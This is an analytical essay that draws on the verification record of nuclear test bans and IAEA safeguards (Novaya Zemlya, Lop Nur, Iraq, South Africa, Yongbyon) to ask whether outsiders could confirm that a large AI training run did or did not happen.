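*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how seismic monitoring works. Each station continuously compares the latest ground motion with its average over a longer period, and registers a seismic wave's arrival when the ratio passes a set level. Computers then look for a single time and place that would explain arrivals at several stations, and analysts review the results. The full network will have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometers, of any point on the continents.

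The analysts then have to work out what caused the shaking. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, which produces strong compressional waves and relatively weak shear waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, and the shear waves are usually stronger.

*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) put the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the explosion at Hiroshima. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It also records much smaller events, but analysts often can't identify those below the threshold. Outsiders have the same difficulty with data centers, because finding one is easier than determining what it computes.

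With a published threshold, anyone can tell what an empty record means. If the network registers nothing suspicious, an ordinary explosion of several kilotonnes almost certainly did not happen, but one of 50 tonnes might have. The CTBTO itself has not always kept to this distinction. Floyd (2025), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Six months later, Rudaw quoted him as "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

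The detection threshold varies by place. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a report in which two experts at a US weapons laboratory say that the network may be able to detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. For those sites, analysts can search for signals that match recordings of past explosions. Kitov estimates that such matching can lower the threshold about tenfold. In earlier trials, matching found 50 to 70 percent more events than the official bulletin listed.

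A state can also weaken the signal by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Liang reports that a 2012 study by the US National Academies put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, but expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in rock, where China conducted its past tests. At those factors, a 400-ton explosion might look like one of 10 to 20 tons. The study also found that a violator could not be sure in advance how much the cavity would weaken the signal. Digging the cavity may be visible from above, and radioactive material may leak out.

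The network's detection threshold is therefore much higher, and less certain, for a state that hides its tests than for one that tests openly. The same gap appeared between concealed and openly operated data centers, but for nuclear tests both cases have measured figures.

### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s, seismologists had more trouble telling explosions from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Time reports that in August 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year, while the United States proposed 20. Moscow withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963, the Soviet Union would again consider two or three, and the United States had come down to seven.

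According to The Harvard Crimson, the US government believed that a state could conceal underground tests below five kilotons and that it needed seven inspections to guard against them. Suppose 50 tremors a year remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random. If one was a nuclear test, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of reaching it and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If five were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 28 percent with three inspections and 55 percent with seven. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

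Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but no calculation of this kind could show that seven were enough and three were too few. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed.

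Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* reported that in April 1963 the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union a compromise, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. This offer also failed. The treaty the two sides signed later that year banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, but left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

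As instruments have improved, governments have moved on to arguing about smaller explosions. The network can now detect an unmuffled explosion of about half a kiloton, a tenth of the size that worried US officials in 1963.

### Effective verification

Since no monitoring system can detect everything, American officials have long used a standard called "effective verification". An agreement meets this standard if the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if smaller violations might go undetected.

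People disagree about which nuclear tests are too small to be militarily significant. The National Academies study, as Liang summarizes it, found that explosions under 100 tons could help a country test the safety of its weapons and develop simple low-yield ones. Explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton could help it work on better designs for the implosion that sets off a bomb. So a state could learn something useful from a test below the 500-tonne threshold. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly because of doubts about verification, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) from SWP, a German foreign-policy institute.

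The second half of the standard, detection in time to respond, would be harder for an AI agreement to meet. A nuclear test is usually one step in a long program, so rivals who learn of it the next day still have time to react before new weapons are in service. A training run ends with a model that its owner can use at once. Daley writes that a system that detects the run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". The journalist asks the question when the six months are over. Even if the analyst's search were certain to find any violation, it would fail the American standard unless the violator still needed a long time to put the model to use.

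### Novaya Zemlya, 1997

On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded a magnitude 3.5 tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. RFE/RL reported that CIA analysts first told senior officials it was a nuclear explosion. They had some reason to suspect one, since Russia was carrying out weapons-related experiments at the site that month.

The monitoring network was still a prototype, and its nearest station, in northern Norway, was out of operation. The network still located the tremor automatically about an hour later (Richards and Kim 1997). The source was under the Kara Sea, where the water is around 400 meters deep, and none of the alternative calculations put it on land. A nuclear test there would have needed an enormous drilling operation at sea.

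To identify the tremor, seismologists used records from a station in northern Finland, outside the network, that had also recorded Soviet nuclear explosions at Novaya Zemlya. Shear waves travel more slowly than compressional waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance. For the 1997 tremor, the gap was about eight seconds longer than for an explosion in 1990, so the source could not have been at the test site. The compressional waves were also too weak, compared with the shear waves, to match the explosions. A small aftershock followed about four hours later, which is common after earthquakes, whereas any aftershock of a small explosion there would have been too weak to detect.

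The US government took longer to reach a conclusion. On November 4, the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) stated that the tremor was "almost certainly" unrelated to the Russian experiments and was not nuclear. It left open whether the cause was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. However, in Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997), seismologist Lynn Sykes of Columbia University described a strong consensus among experts in four countries that it was a small earthquake.

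This case is encouraging for open-source analysts because scientists using data from outside the official network reached the right answer before the government did. However, they could compare the tremor with recordings of real nuclear explosions from the same islands, while an analyst looking at a data center has no comparable data from known training runs. The seismologists also had to explain only one tremor, not show that the experiments at the test site had involved no nuclear explosion at all. The CIA's expert panel warned that very small tests are hard to identify.

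### Lop Nur, 2020

On February 6, 2026, US official Thomas DiNanno accused China of conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of using decoupling to hide its testing. Floyd replied the same day that the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" at the time of the alleged test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) then published an interview in which a Chinese ambassador cited Floyd's statement as evidence against the accusation.

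The United States then gave an exact time, 9:18 GMT, and a magnitude of 2.75. On February 17, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at that time. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

The two statements are compatible. The network's data are good evidence against a large, unmuffled explosion, but the United States alleged a small, muffled one, which the network could easily have failed to identify. China's use of the first statement was therefore a mistake, and it would also be a mistake to treat the two small events as proof of a test.

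Independent analysts have not settled the matter. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, also found a small signal. The signal's compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion, but NORSAR cautioned that natural earthquakes can look similar when observed from a single good station. NORSAR concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation. In Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026), the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright said a chemical explosion of a few tons could have caused the shaking.

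Analysts also disagree about where the event took place. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese institute JIIA, notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 kilometers from the test site. SWP places the event directly beneath the site. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found no seismic event at the site in the geological databases it searched, and its satellite images were inconclusive.

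SWP calls the seismic evidence inconclusive but makes the most detailed case for taking the accusation seriously. It suggests that the second signal came from a cavity collapsing after the explosion. The State Department estimates that the signal corresponds to 10 tons of TNT, and SWP multiplies this by 20 to 40 to allow for muffling, which gives 200 to 400 tons. SWP considers that too large for the chemical explosions the treaty permits.

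This reasoning is partly circular. The larger figure holds only if someone muffled the explosion, and the main reason to think so is the suspicion that it was a secret nuclear test. Without muffling, the estimate stays at 10 tons. The collapse theory also has a problem, because a cavity would collapse where the explosion took place, and the CTBTO's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometers apart. The locations of such weak events are uncertain, though, so the distance doesn't rule the theory out.

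Kitov ran a new search of the network's data for June 21 to 23, matching them against 76 earlier events in the region. The official bulletin lists one event in the area over those days, at magnitude 3.87, which Kitov considers too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. The new search produced 30 events, which no analyst has reviewed. Most fell within working hours and in places with known activity, which suggests mining. The study neither identifies a nuclear test nor rules one out, but it shows how many small events a standard search can miss, even in an area that monitors know to watch.

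Better evidence may already exist. Paul Richards, who worked on the 1997 case, told Science that China's earthquake agency surely has data from closer stations. Once in force, the treaty would also allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site.

### Why assurance exposes secrets

Governments often refuse inspections that might settle such cases. Daley takes an explanation from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. The access a state needs to confirm that its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a later war. More assurance therefore tends to mean exposing more secrets. The problem is worst when a state can't monitor from a distance and forbidden work would take place in the same buildings as permitted work.

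That description fits AI data centers well. Daley considers an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a stated size and let each other monitor it. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what they are computing. The answers would also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, which sites do military work, and how a company trains its best models.

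Daley argues, more originally, that attempts to solve this problem can make it worse. A state that fears spying restricts what it shares. Its rival is then less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis doesn't necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden run in records may also be able to infer military secrets from them.

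Daley's proposed remedy is monitoring that reveals only whether the inspected side is complying, and lets that side check what the monitors collected. Cryptographic methods might do this, but Daley concedes that nobody knows whether they would withstand a determined state. Panda and McKeon, writing about nuclear arms, also consider politics a bigger obstacle to verification than technology.

Seismic monitoring mostly avoids this trade-off, since waves recorded 1,000 kilometers away show that a bomb went off but little about its design. Public evidence about data centers avoids it too, because it can be gathered without entering the buildings. But most of the evidence that would answer the journalist's question is inside, where the secrets are also kept.

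### What a threshold for training runs would take

Test-ban monitors have measured the performance of their sensor network and agree on what an explosion looks like in the data, so they can publish the size above which they would detect one. An analyst looking for training runs has a changing collection of images, permits and filings that nobody designed for the purpose, and no agreed sign separates a forbidden run from lawful computing. Nobody can therefore state a number of FLOP above which public evidence would reveal a run.

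The nearest substitute is a ceiling on training compute based on how many chips exist. ChinaTalk's upper estimate for China, 4.8 million H100-equivalents, would allow about 3×10^28 FLOP in six months at 16-bit precision. If that estimate is right, no larger run took place there. But the ceiling is about thirty times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra and 300 times the journalist's limit. It is also only a limit on what was possible, and doesn't show how large a run would have to be for anyone to detect it.

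Seismologists measure what they can detect by setting off explosions themselves. On September 30, 2026, the United States detonated chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The explosion, set off in a tunnel, was meant to imitate a muffled nuclear test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). Because the experimenters know the explosion's time, place and size, they can check which instruments recorded it and how clearly.

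The equivalent for AI would be a series of training runs of known size. Companies would privately record when and where each run took place, and analysts without access to those records would search for it using only public evidence. The analysts would also have to judge periods without a run, so that the organizers could count false alarms. Everyone would have to agree beforehand on what counts as finding a run, and naming a data center that could have hosted it should not be enough.

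By testing runs of several sizes, the organizers could plot how the chance of detection rises with FLOP. The threshold would be the size at which that chance reaches an agreed level, such as 90 percent. Runs that someone tried to hide would need separate tests. For these, Daley recommends independent replication and a trusted panel that publishes its conclusions and their uncertainty but keeps the methods secret, so that violators don't learn how to avoid detection. The organizers would also have to repeat the tests as chips change, because a threshold measured on H100s would be too low for the more efficient B200s.

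Such a program could take a long time. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing and testing the test ban's monitoring system, and argues that AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises.

The number of test runs needed depends on how much assurance the reader wants. If analysts found five out of five, the reader could be 95 percent confident that they detect more than 53 percent of runs, which is about what the neutral state needed. Showing a detection rate above 90 percent with the same confidence would take 29 out of 29. The suspicious rival wanted a detection probability of nearly 99 percent, and showing a rate above 99 percent would take 299 out of 299.

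## Iraq and nuclear safeguards: ruling out hidden programs

Secret uranium enrichment plants and data centers do not send seismic waves across borders as nuclear explosions do, so the journalist's task is closer to that of inspectors looking for hidden weapons programs than to that of seismologists. Iraq is the best-known case because outsiders got it wrong in both directions. Before 1991, inspectors reported no problems there while Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence agencies were confident that Iraq was hiding weapons, but it had destroyed most of them about twelve years earlier.

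### Inspecting only what Iraq declared

The IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material are called safeguards. In the 1980s, its inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They counted the reactor fuel and compared it with what Iraq had declared. The agency correctly reported that none was missing.

Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method from the Second World War that most experts considered obsolete. Some of this work took place in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. The main plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and coalition aircraft bombed it during the 1991 Gulf War without knowing what it was. Inspectors uncovered the program only after the war, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers.

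The agency's statements about the fuel were true, but they provided almost no evidence that Iraq had no weapons program, because inspectors who checked only declared material had almost no chance of finding a hidden program. An AI agreement that let inspectors audit only declared training runs would have the same weakness.

### Weapons Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. The best account of what Iraq did instead is *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. The team judged that Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear program the same year. Iraqi leaders also decided not to declare their biological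 weapons program and ordered all evidence of it erased, destroying much of the proof they would later need to show that Iraq had disarmed.

In 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, fled the country. Iraq then admitted that it had hidden missiles and components, but said it had destroyed them by late 1991. The UN could not verify this and became more suspicious of Iraq's later statements. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), UN inspectors made considerable progress in dismantling Iraq's weapons between 1991 and 1998, but could never verify that it had destroyed everything.

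In January 2003, Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document listed only 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In February, Blix warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that this agent existed, though he could not rule it out.

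Many American analysts did jump to that conclusion. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that they had skewed their work by "requiring proof that Iraq did not have WMD [weapons of mass destruction]" (quoted in OnTheIssues, 2005). The Arms Control Association summarizes a related finding that, because Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before, analysts presumed it was still doing so and dismissed evidence that it had none.

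The gaps in Iraq's records were weak evidence of hidden weapons. They showed that Iraq had not destroyed everything in front of inspectors, but they were little help in determining whether it had kept weapons or destroyed them in secret, because it would lack the paperwork either way.

The presumption of concealment did more damage, because it let analysts explain away every search that found nothing. Given Iraq's history of lying, it was not foolish to begin the winter of 2002 thinking it 90 percent likely that Iraq had large stocks. But a search that found nothing should have lowered that figure to 82 percent if inspectors had an even chance of finding such stocks, and to 47 percent if they had a 90 percent chance. Analysts who were still at 90 percent in March were in effect assuming that inspectors had no chance of finding them.

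Analysts also misread satellite images. The commission found that the United States had started photographing suspect sites more often, and that analysts mistook some of what the extra images showed for an increase in activity. An open-source analyst who buys more images of a data center after someone has accused its owner could easily make the same mistake. The Iraq Survey Group later investigated 11 large ammunition depots with possible links to chemical weapons and found plausible innocent explanations for the activity there. It found that there had been no chemical weapons activity at Musayyib, the depot with supposedly the strongest link.

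Iraq's obstruction had several causes, though it seemed to confirm the suspicion. Saddam wanted the UN to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted to limit foreign intrusion, avoid losing face and look strong to his enemies, above all Iran. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could presume that an uncooperative party has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation, or could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The procedural rule looks safer after Iraq, because anyone could establish that Iraq had broken its duty to cooperate without guessing whether it had a hidden program. The journalist's analyst can use neither rule, because a company has no duty to answer an outsider's questions.

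Inspectors in Iraq were more accurate than analysts working from a distance. On March 7, 2003, after about three months of renewed inspections, the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no plausible indication of a revived nuclear program, and in fact there was none.

Even the Iraq Survey Group, which worked under a military occupation and could question captured officials, had to qualify its findings. Iraq had too many conventional munitions to examine them all, so the group inspected the sites it thought most likely to hold chemical weapons. Iraq had declared 157 bombs filled with biological agents, and the group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132. Fragments of the other 25 may still be undiscovered. One official had kept some bacterial seed stocks until the group recovered them in 2003. The overall finding is still convincing, mostly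 because interviews and captured documents supported it where digging alone would not have been enough.

### From correct declarations to complete ones

The IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's hidden program before 1991 forced it to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if everything on it is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. In 1997, after four years of work on reform, the agency's member states adopted the model for the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its basic safeguards agreement. A state with a protocol must also report on places that may hold no nuclear material covered by the older rules, such as uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more locations at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

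The additional information helps because a hidden bomb program needs inputs. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, staff list the plausible sequences of steps by which a state could obtain enough material for a weapon, without judging whether the state wants one. In one of the glossary's examples, a state takes spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts plutonium at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at an undeclared site. Inspectors could expose the program by detecting any one of these steps, even if they never found the undeclared site.

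After evaluating everything it knows about a state, the IAEA can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. To do so, it must find no indication that the state diverted declared material or secretly produced material at declared sites, and no indication of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the country. It first drew this conclusion in 1999.

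The agency words the broader conclusion as a fact, although it found only that there was no sign of anything wrong. In the glossary, it acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible and claims to offer only "credible assurances". It is reasonable to conclude that nothing was there if a good search found nothing, so the agency draws that conclusion only for states that have accepted the Additional Protocol. It concludes less about other states, as its results for 2024 show. The figures in the table come from the IAEA.

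| Basis for the agency's work | Number of states, 2024 | What the agency concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Full safeguards, no Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
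| Full safeguards under an outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material | 15 | No conclusion |
| Safeguards on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | Those items remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary safeguards in the five recognized nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed |

Many of the 15 states without a conclusion are small countries that probably have no nuclear program. But the IAEA explains that their old protocol suspends both the state's duty to report its nuclear material and the agency's right to check. Inspectors would therefore find nothing even if there were something to find, so the agency does not present the lack of findings as reassurance.

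The agency can also withhold the broader conclusion from a state it does not suspect. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the European Union regretted that Ukraine again did not receive the conclusion for 2025. Inspectors could not verify some of Ukraine's material because of conditions outside its control, but they found no indications of a proliferation concern. In Iran, the agency could draw no conclusion about material previously declared at several facilities. Its current head, Rafael Grossi, said in September 2026 that inspectors had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

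No state is known to have had a secret weapons program while it held the broader conclusion. That record is encouraging, but most of those states probably never attempted one, so it is weak evidence of how often the agency would catch a state that did.

The United States and China, both in the last row of the table, are allowed nuclear weapons, so the agency has never had to establish that either country has no hidden military program. An AI agreement between them would need a kind of assurance that nuclear safeguards have not provided for either.

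The agency's conclusions also depend on extensive access. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images. The journalist's analyst could buy the satellite images but has no equivalent of the field verifications, cameras or seals.

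### Significant quantities and timely detection

Inspectors use a threshold called a significant quantity rather than trying to account for every gram. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The threshold is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium that a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

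Timely detection means discovering that material is missing before the state could turn it into bomb parts. The glossary estimates that the conversion takes seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, one to three months for material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In Iraq, inspectors visited about every six months to check fuel that contained highly enriched uranium. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash program to extract that uranium for a bomb, but the war interrupted it.

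The agency's numerical goals date from 1977, when an expert group proposed values for the significant quantity, detection time, detection probability and false alarm rate. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* stresses that the agency accepted these values as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The experts recommended a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, with false alarms below 5 percent. In practice, the effort varies with the material. One less intensive check in the glossary is verifying fresh fuel with a 50 percent chance of detecting gross defects, such as dummy fuel.

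Inspectors can calculate such a probability because they have a list of the items to be checked. Suppose a store contains 200 fuel assemblies, and a state would have to replace at least 10 with dummies to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors who test 13 assemblies at random have about a 50 percent chance of picking at least one dummy. They must test 41 to raise that chance to 90 percent. The same arithmetic would work for inspectors of an AI company if they had a full list of its servers and could check what a random sample had been used for.

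Nobody can do this calculation for a secret plant, because there is no list to sample from. The 90 to 95 percent goal therefore applies to declared material, which inspectors were already checking fairly well in Iraq before 1991. It is also below the almost 99 percent that a very suspicious rival would need.

Measurement error is another limit. A large plant may extract 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel each year, so an error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Someone adding up the world's AI chips has the same problem, but nuclear inspectors can also use cameras and seals. Even so, Roberts points out in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the agency lacks the resources to meet its timeliness goals at every facility.

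For the journalist's claim, the nearest thing to a significant quantity is the 16,300 H100-equivalents that could complete the run in six months. Timely detection would mean noticing the run within those six months, but public evidence usually appears later.

### South Africa's records

South Africa is the most encouraging case for establishing a negative. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material, and the IAEA had to judge whether the declaration was complete. The worry was that South Africa had produced more highly enriched uranium than it admitted and kept some.

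Inspectors tested this by reconstructing the enrichment plant's operating history. Enrichment splits natural uranium into a product rich in uranium-235 and waste poor in it, and the two together must contain as much uranium-235 as went in. An undeclared stock of product would leave a shortfall in this balance. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy. South Africa gave the inspectors the plant's operating records and access to former staff, and the inspectors concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration.

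President F. W. de Klerk first disclosed in March 1993 that the bombs had existed. By then, inspectors had already reported finding no evidence that the declared inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. Their finding was correct, although nobody had told them that much of the material had been for bombs.

South Africa also destroyed documents, including many that described how to build its weapons. But those documents would have been little help in counting uranium, and the production records survived. Iraq secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 and left no comparable records of what had become of them. A company that routinely deletes old training logs to free up storage could likewise be unable to account for its past training runs, even if it had done nothing wrong. An AI agreement would therefore need to specify from the start which logs companies must keep.

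South Africa's cooperation mattered at least as much as its records. The government had given up its weapons voluntarily and wanted others to believe it, so it let inspectors go almost anywhere. Even then, the agency did not draw the broader conclusion for South Africa until 2010.

### The enrichment hall at Yongbyon

North Korea's enrichment program showed how much outsiders can miss at a site they watch closely. In November 2010, officials took three visitors from Stanford University, including the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, to the Yongbyon nuclear complex. From a viewing area, they saw a modern hall with what their hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, when it was part of a reactor fuel plant. The North Koreans said they had begun installing the centrifuges in April 2009, the month they expelled international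 inspectors.

The public learned what was inside the building at Yongbyon only because North Korea chose to show it. Yongbyon was among the most photographed nuclear sites in the world, and satellite images showed the building's new blue roof. A satellite search could similarly miss chips in a reused factory.

Hecker estimated that the hall could produce up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea used it for weapons, which is more than one significant quantity. A centrifuge plant of that size needs well under a megawatt of electricity, while the journalist's six-month run needs at least 13 megawatts, so a building refitted for the run should give off far more heat. That heat would make the building easier to find than a centrifuge plant, although a warm building is less suspicious than a centrifuge.

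The visit also made any claim about the rest of the country harder to support. Hecker doubted that North Korea could have installed so many working centrifuges in a year and a half without first developing them elsewhere. The plant was therefore good evidence of another site, which nobody had publicly located. Similarly, an analyst who unexpectedly finds a working cluster of AI chips should wonder where its operators learned to run it, and whether the census of data centers is complete.

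### How far the comparison with AI holds

Like nuclear material, chips come from few producers, which helps inspectors. Chips are also easier to account for, because inspectors can count them exactly but can only estimate the amount of plutonium dissolved in a tank. Daley sketches an arrangement that borrows heavily from nuclear safeguards. A joint technical body would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when it found a discrepancy. The two states would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach.

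A state with ordinary reactor fuel still has to enrich it further or extract plutonium from it before it can make a bomb, and inspectors can look for signs of either step. A company that lawfully owns 16,300 H100s already has everything it needs in one room, and only has to change what the chips are computing to start a training run. There are also more sites to check. IAEA inspectors cover about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, while commercial databases list more than 6,000 data centers, nearly all of which have ordinary uses.

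The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is also fairly stable. The agency has for decades set the "significant quantity" of plutonium at 8 kilograms, although critics have long argued that a skilled state could build a bomb with less. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so an AI agency would have to keep revising its equivalent threshold.

Computing, unlike nuclear work, leaves no residue, and for a claim about the past this is the most serious difference between them. Iran tried to clean up several undeclared sites, but inspectors still found uranium particles there. In June 2025, the IAEA's head concluded from this and other evidence that the sites had belonged to a secret nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. The particles had outlasted the program by more than fifteen years. A chip used for six months on a forbidden run carries no such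 trace, and its owner can move the finished model elsewhere on a few hard drives.

A training run leaves behind mostly records and people's memories, the same kinds of evidence that settled the nuclear question in South Africa and, after the invasion, in Iraq. Using either requires access. An analyst with only public evidence lacks that access, and so is in roughly the same position as the IAEA in the 15 states for which it draws no conclusion.

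The outlook is better for governments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) concludes that enough preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. This preparation would include secure ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets, and a basic verification system that states could quickly extend once they had the political will.

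Panda and McKeon, writing from experience of nuclear policy, think the nuclear analogy is troubled in general but helps in some areas, including verification. Their first lesson is to avoid worst-case thinking. They argue that the more dangerous a technology is, the harder it becomes for governments to set aside the worst possibilities, and fear of a Soviet first strike never entirely left American planning. A cautious analyst should still use the worst case, a clever violator, to estimate the probability that a search would detect a violation, but should not assume that such a violator exists. The analysts who assessed Iraq in 2003 let the worst case determine their conclusion as well.

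Panda and McKeon also call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". They urge experts to start on the technical work even while an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange among verification experts. The article's opening photograph shows a precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. An AI exchange could begin with a more mundane question, such as which records a data center should keep and for how long. Iraq and the UN had not settled the equivalent question by the time the weapons were gone.

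## Reaching and wording a finding

After searching the images, filings and chip records, an analyst still has to write a conclusion. Two claims from recent years about which training runs did or didn't happen are now old enough to check, and the wording mattered a lot in both.

### The pause that companies were asked to take in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. A week later, Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause.

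The letter gave no threshold in FLOP either. The Future of Life Institute's FAQ described the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which is not the same as "more powerful". OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders couldn't have applied either version precisely. If the later estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP is right, a developer could have matched GPT-4's run within the six months on about 3,400 H100s.

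At least one very large run fell partly within the period. On May 10, 2023, seven weeks after the letter, Google announced at its developer conference that its next model, Gemini, was still in training. In December, it presented the finished model as better than GPT-4 on most tests, though the comparison depends on the measure. In Google's technical report, the largest Gemini model scored higher than GPT-4 on MMLU, a long multiple-choice exam, when both could reason through many attempts, but lower with a simpler method.

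Google never published how much computation it used to train Gemini. SemiAnalysis had forecast that before the end of 2023 Google would use five times as much computation for pretraining, the first stage of training, as GPT-4 had. That would be just over 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that no model passed that mark until Grok-3 in February 2025, so the forecast was probably too high. Epoch AI also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. Gemini may well have exceeded GPT-4's total, but nobody outside Google can document by how much.

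OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Nothing that has come out since contradicts this. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, probably as its first attempt at a GPT-5. But Altman's statement covered only a model called GPT-5, and outsiders in 2023 could not confirm even that.

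Six months after the letter was published, the Guardian (2023) reported that it had failed to bring about a pause. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, blamed a "race to the bottom" among the companies. A careful outsider could have written at the time that Google had been training a model likely to rival GPT-4 and that the model's size was unknown.

That finding would have been correct, but it would have rested on Google's own announcement. No company had agreed to pause, so none had a reason to keep quiet. Even now, satellite analysts could not easily settle the question, because the public census of AI data centers mostly leaves out sites already operating before 2024.

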